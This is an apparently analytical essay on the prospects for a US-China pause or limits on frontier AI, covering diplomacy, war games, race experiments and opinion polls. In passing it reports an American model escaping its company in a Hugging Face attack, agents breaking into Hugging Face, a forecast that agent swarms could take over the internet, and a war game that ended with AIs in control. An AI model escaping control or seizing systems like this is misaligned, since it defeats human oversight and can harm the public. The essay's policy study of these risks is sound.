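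Biden and Xi set a written precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow enough for both militaries to accept easily, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

Conventional weapons are harder to limit because speed is useful in battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He added that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

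### Why these measures are not restraint

War on the Rocks describes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Such measures do not limit what either side may build, so a developer in Beijing or San Francisco could double the size of its next training run without breaking any of them. No inspectors check what the governments report through the channel, and a government that reports nothing faces no penalty.

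A paper from Tsinghua CISS warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. In such cases, a phone call could help prevent a disaster, even between governments that are racing to develop AI as fast as they can.

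#### The case that they prepare the ground

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a process that would take at least one to two years. The two governments would start with measures on dangers they both already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and might later take up recursive self-improvement and loss of control. Both would need institutions that can define a threshold and test whether a model has crossed it.

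An agreement to limit capability would need the same things. If American and Chinese testers compared methods now, the two governments could later write a limit that meant the same in both countries. Reports through the channel could also build trust. Because admitting to an accident is embarrassing, an honest report would be some evidence of a government's good faith, though fairly weak evidence.

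In the earlier example where racing carried a risk of 35 to 40 per cent, a side would accept an agreement if it was at least 47 per cent confident that its rival would comply. Talks that raised its confidence from 40 to 50 per cent would therefore lead it to accept. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talks would not change the decision, because each side does better by racing whatever its rival does.

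The Cold War offers some support. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and American presidents used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987, the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which would exchange information but not limit weapons. The centers soon carried the notifications required under the INF Treaty, which did limit weapons.

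#### The case that they replace limits

However, an arms race can continue for years despite good communication. The superpowers signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles only in 1972, nine years after they set up the hotline. By then, according to later estimates, the Soviet stockpile of warheads had more than tripled.

War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. A president under pressure to act can point to the talks, and Trump could already tell reporters in November that he had agreed on guardrails.

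Such measures might even weaken the case for a pause by making the race safer. Suppose the incident channel cuts the risk of disaster in a race from 10 to 8 per cent. Racing is then worth 38 points instead of 35 to each of the equal rivals. If the risk under a pause stays at 4 per cent, the most each would give up for a pause falls from 9 points to 6. The effect disappears if the channel makes a pause safer by the same amount. Both sides are better off with the channel in either case, so the possible effect is a poor argument against it, though it is a reason to doubt that a pause would follow.

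In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support the talks but want to limit them to a modest exchange of technical practices, leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, so that the talks do not stall as they did in Geneva. A narrow agenda would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also exclude most of what the two sides could trade for a slowdown.

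Another weakness is that China tends to suspend talks on one subject over disputes about another. It suspended climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. A dispute about Taiwan could end the AI dialogue in the same way, perhaps during a crisis, when it would be most useful.

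The Cold War record suggests that communication channels help governments carry out limits they already want, but it gives much less reason to think that such channels make governments want limits.

### What could change the answers

#### A severe incident

The Cuban Missile Crisis led Washington and Moscow to install a hotline, and an AI disaster could frighten Washington and Beijing into doing more than they have. But they might communicate more and still not accept limits. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on giving each other early notice of such accidents, but they did not agree to build fewer reactors.

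The effect would also depend on whom each government blamed. If an American model escaped from an American company and did enormous damage, Bessent's argument that staying at the frontier is the best defence would be harder to make. If attackers used a Chinese model to do the same damage, he would seem to be proved right. In the Hugging Face attack, an American model did escape from an American company, and Trump still refused to slow down two months later, but that attack did little harm.

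Governments would also need to agree on what had happened. Investigators may take months to trace a cyberattack, and each government would have reasons to doubt the other's account. The incident channel could help them agree, provided they had used it honestly before.

#### A clear view of who leads

Trump's estimate of a one-to-two-year US lead is far above ChinaTalk's six to seven months. Suppose, as in the earlier example of unequal rivals, that each month of lead adds 3.3 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. If Washington thinks it is 12 months ahead, it will want terms that give it at least an 83 per cent chance. If Beijing thinks the gap is six and a half months, it will accept terms that give Washington at most about a 75 per cent chance, so they cannot agree.

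Shared tests of their models could bring the two estimates closer together. If both sides believed the lead was six and a half months, for example, both would accept anything between about 66 and 75 per cent.

Such tests could also backfire. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that openness can make a highly decisive race more dangerous. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. If a test showed he was wrong, Washington might become more willing to negotiate, or more determined to widen the gap.

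#### Domestic opinion

American voters have influenced a president's position on arms control before. In June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in May 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution in favour of one. Reagan opposed the freeze, but he took a milder tone towards Moscow in a speech in January 1984, the year he stood for re-election. The two countries did not sign a treaty to destroy missiles until 1987, after the Soviet leadership had changed.

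Chinese leaders worry about anything that could threaten the Communist Party's rule, even though they do not face competitive elections. War on the Rocks notes that China judges the risks of AI partly by what they mean for the Party. Beijing has accepted large commercial losses for political reasons before, notably in its 2021 crackdown on technology companies. If its leaders saw advanced AI as a threat to their control, they might slow it down without waiting for Washington. Outsiders would have trouble telling such a decision from a temporary campaign.

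#### Pressure from other states

Britain is trying to get both powers to sign a global AI agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered in September to broker one while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" when they meet in November 2027.

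The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists what the British government wants the compact to cover. People should be able to intervene when a system departs from its goals, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should evaluate models, and governments should encourage beneficial uses while limiting misuse. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) gives a similar account. The plan does not aim to stop development, so Washington and Beijing could sign it and still race, though independent evaluation could give outsiders some of the access that a later limit would need.

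Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Burnham needs approval from both the United States and China, and he will probably avoid any major move in Miami in December, when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump. He would begin with private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

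The timetable is slow compared with the dangers that worry Burnham. In September, Amodei forecast that a swarm of agents might take over the internet in six to twelve months. If that happened, it would be before the Manchester summit.

Britain has expertise to offer. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, AP reports, and the government wants to help other countries evaluate models. But Britain gives up little by asking for restraint, because it has far less computing power and fewer developers than the United States or China. It has also decided to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Passing a law that bound developers in Britain first would make its call for restraint more convincing, although it might drive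 some of them away.

King Charles has had an easier task with the companies. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others came to Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles, including one that developers and users of AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, which probably made the executives more willing to attend.

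A coalition could also go ahead without the great powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty made the weapon disreputable, and the United States has used hardly any since. But several of Russia's neighbours began to leave the treaty in 2025 because they feared an invasion. Washington and Beijing also both think AI will be central to a great power's strength, which landmines never were.

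Middle powers have more leverage where the leaders depend on them. The Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and The National reports Dutch opposition to a new American measure against China's access to chips. A coalition that included the Netherlands could in principle make supplies conditional on both powers accepting a limit, but ASML's machines contain essential American parts, which Washington could withhold in retaliation.

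## What simulations, experiments and surveys show

Neither the companies nor the two governments have yet had to answer an offer of equal limits backed by inspections, so their record cannot show how they would respond. Researchers have looked for clues by having people play rival leaders, paying volunteers to race each other in experiments, simulating competitors on computers and asking voters what they would accept.

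### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments or companies in an invented future, and a moderator decides the results of their choices. In one such exercise, "Intelligence Rising", players represent countries such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

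Players often reached international agreements but then struggled to maintain them. The study describes patterns the moderators noticed and does not count how the games ended, so it does not show how often players agreed to restrain themselves.

In one five-player game, the American side led an effort midway through to stop all work on advanced AI through an international agreement. But the Chinese player had been putting large resources into secret moves since the first round, and by then had a powerful advantage in cyber operations. An agreement at that point would have left the advantage in place unless inspectors could find it.

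Players can also use pressure before they try to bargain. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, had become more likely.

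The American team's choice is some evidence of how experienced people might behave. The higher risk of invasion is only the moderator's opinion of how Beijing would react. Another pattern from these games, that cutting off chips slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable, is also only the moderator's opinion.

#### RAND's exercises

RAND runs shorter exercises in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the American president on a crisis. The exercises require no preparation and have only two turns. RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team.

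*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also favoured a more aggressive response if they thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

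This is roughly what the payoff models predict. But nobody played China, so the groups could recommend an agreement without finding out whether China would accept it.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs that began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. This supports the earlier suggestion that even a severe incident would not push governments towards restraint unless they agreed on its cause.

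RAND's researchers use the games to find out which questions matter in a problem that nobody understands well yet. They planned to compare policies only after running each scenario enough times.

#### A willing leader and a willing follower

The AI Futures Project runs a longer exercise that takes six hours or more. Someone who played two versions published an account of how differently they ended. In the first, the US government was more competent and far more worried about AI than the players thought realistic. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and humans stayed in control.

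In the second version, China was the worried and competent country. The American government and companies behaved roughly as players expected them to in real life. China made its own proposal for a pause but failed to win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States, and the AIs ended up in control.

The player explained that the United States would probably win the race if talks failed, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had nothing comparable to offer a leading country that did not fear losing control of AI. The earlier bargaining example works the same way.

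Two games are limited evidence for that conclusion. The organisers decided in advance which government would want a pause and built the American advantage in compute into the scenario. The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to act. One organiser thought China could have been bolder, and wanted to play again to see whether China could win by pushing for a deal early.

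The AI Futures Project, which organises the exercise, also has its own view about pauses. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The exercise still has some value, but a moderator who thinks a race will end in disaster is likely to run games that end that way.

Players in every such exercise know that nobody will lose an election, a company or a war, so they can propose a bold treaty, or break one, more readily than a president could. The exercises are more useful for identifying ways an agreement might fail than for estimating how likely it is to succeed.

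### Experiments with a safety choice

An experiment can show more clearly what makes people take risks, because researchers can change one rule at a time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them as rival companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2 if both players chose it and 1 if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

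A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, these rules give roughly the following expected payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
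|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

In the 10 per cent group, two players who both took every risk did slightly better than two who took none, so they had no reason to want an agreement. Players in the other groups would have gained a great deal from mutual restraint. But they faced a harsh version of the prisoner's dilemma, because a single Unsafe choice, at a risk of 10 per cent or less, was enough to overtake a careful rival and win the whole prize.

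#### What the players did

Players in all three groups often chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. They also could not predict players' choices from a separate test of their willingness to gamble.

People in the 10 per cent group seem to have taken more risks than the others, judging by the paper's statistics, although one of its captions gives the opposite result. The researchers added this group after the first results surprised them.

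They then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's choices. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both sides had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again.

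If people do copy a rival's risks, a developer may slow the race by visibly taking care, or speed it up by visibly cutting corners. Osgood's scheme of small, announced concessions also relies on rivals copying each other. But the data cannot prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because everything that happened earlier in the race also affected each choice.

The experiment leaves out much of what matters for a pause. Players could not talk, sign an agreement or send inspectors. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the main argument for a pause is that one developer's mistake could hurt everyone. Both players would have a stronger reason to hold back if one player's disaster hurt them both.

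The volunteers were ordinary internet users, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and they played for small sums. A chief executive has advisers, shareholders and months to think, any of which could make the choice more careful or more competitive. Fernández Domingos and Han want future experiments to add monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns. Han received funding for the project from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint.

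#### Simulated competitors

To explain the players' behaviour, the two researchers also simulated a population of competitors. Each competitor follows one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Competitors tend to switch to strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

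When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, the competitors that always chose Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the winning strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start Safe and then copy. High risk in the simulation therefore favours competitors who are careful as long as their rival is. They behave like the parties in an assurance game, and a conditional pledge would suit them.

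These results come from a version of the model in which competitors nearly always copy a more profitable strategy. To match the real players, the researchers had to make imitation much more random. In the version that fitted best, a competitor who sees another strategy earning 20 points more adopts it only 55 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The match is therefore weak evidence that people were following any of the four strategies.

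#### Pledges with penalties

Han and three co-authors had earlier used simulations to test agreements directly, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In their model, competitors in a race choose whether to pledge in pairs to act safely. Those who pledge accept a penalty, imposed by their partner or an institution, if they break their word.

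The researchers compared this with penalising every competitor that took risks. A blanket penalty can do harm when the technology is not very dangerous, because it also suppresses risks worth taking. A regulator would often have trouble telling whether this is the case, since there is little data on a technology's dangers early in its development, as *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) points out. According to the summary in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), voluntary pledges produced high levels of whatever behaviour was best for the group, whether the risk was high or low.

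For real developers, the most important part of this result is the penalty. Anthropic's conditional pledge of June 2026 and the White House Accord are both voluntary, and neither includes a penalty that the company accepted in advance. A penalty also works only if somebody notices the breach, which is much harder inside an AI company than in a simulation. The simulations therefore support pledges that include inspections and sanctions, but provide little support for the promises that companies have made so far.

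In another of the group's simulations, competitors formed a network in which a few had many more links than the rest. Private and common interests conflicted less severely than in a uniform population, which reduced the need for regulation. It is unclear whether this applies to frontier AI, where a handful of developers all watch one another closely.

Experiments with people support the idea that talking and penalties work best together. In a 1992 study by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups of eight students drew income from a shared resource that they could easily overuse. Groups that could talk did better than those that could not, even though nothing enforced their promises. Groups that talked and also chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result. But the students could see how much the whole group had taken, and none of them could win the resource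 outright.

### Surveys

Voters' stated support for a pause depends partly on whether the survey question mentions a rival.

#### Support for a pause in general

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults from the summer of 2025. The question described a proposal by some experts to temporarily pause development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven per cent of respondents were in favour, 16 per cent were opposed and 17 per cent were not sure. Thirty-six per cent of all respondents were strongly in favour.

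The wording of the survey question makes a pause easy to support. It mentions experts in favour but none against, calls the pause temporary, and doesn't say how long it would last. It also doesn't say who would pause. One respondent may have pictured a worldwide halt and another a law that bound only American companies, and both would count as supporters.

Other polls found similar unease but did not ask about a pause. In May 2026, 71 per cent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll said that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The following month, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that a majority supported binding oversight and 86 per cent supported a guaranteed off switch. A company could install an off switch and keep racing, so that figure does not show how many people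 would accept slower progress.

#### When the question mentions China

In a December 2025 Fox News survey, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI that manages the risks over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But the word "careful" may have favored that answer, and a government could claim to be careful while still trying to stay ahead of its rivals.

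An April 2026 poll by Change Research, an American polling firm, came closer to the real trade-off by asking voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and protecting America's lead. Most preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

These voters accepted some risk that only one side would hold back. They should be at least as willing to accept a pause that China joined, unless they expect China to cheat. Some voters who put keeping the lead first might also agree to a joint pause, because it would leave the lead roughly intact. Support for a joint pause could therefore be higher than either poll suggests, but neither of them asked about one, and nor did Verasight, so the size of any increase is a guess.

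The answers also depend on which country voters think is ahead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults which country was more advanced in developing AI. Among men, 31 per cent said China and 18 per cent the United States. Among women, 41 per cent said China and 7 per cent the United States. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name the United States, but in both parties more people named China.

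Trump and most of the analysts quoted earlier believe the United States is ahead. A voter who thinks the country has already lost its lead gives up little by saying that safety matters more. The same voter might still object to a freeze because it would seem to lock the United States into second place. If a president announced a pause and said America was winning, public opinion could move either way.

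Respondents also face no consequences for their answers. They do not lose a contract, see their pension fund fall or worry about a Chinese breakthrough the following month. Opponents of a real pause would spend heavily to remind them of these risks, so the polls are best read as measuring support before a campaign against a pause.

#### AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, they asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of falling behind.

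About 35 per cent of researchers preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress, even though any slowdown would have applied to every rival. Distrust of competitors was therefore not the obstacle for those who didn't want slower progress, and better verification would not have changed their answer.

The survey is old for this field, since it came before AI systems wrote most of a leading company's code and before agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter had seen the first of these, but because they chose to sign, the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues would have agreed. RAND selects its players for their careers and institutional experience, and they were also divided.

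#### Opinion in China

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, led by the computer scientist Yi Zeng, surveyed 566 Chinese respondents online over two days. About 27 per cent supported a six-month pause on giant AI models, while more than 90 per cent supported ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in products.

The figures of 27 per cent in China and 67 per cent in the United States are hard to compare. The Chinese survey was small, took place more than two years before the American one and asked about a specific proposal from an American organisation, at a time when American models were well ahead. Respondents might have seen a six-month pause as a chance for China to catch up, or as an attempt to hold it back. People in China may also hesitate to tell a stranger what they think about a technology that their government has made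 a national priority.
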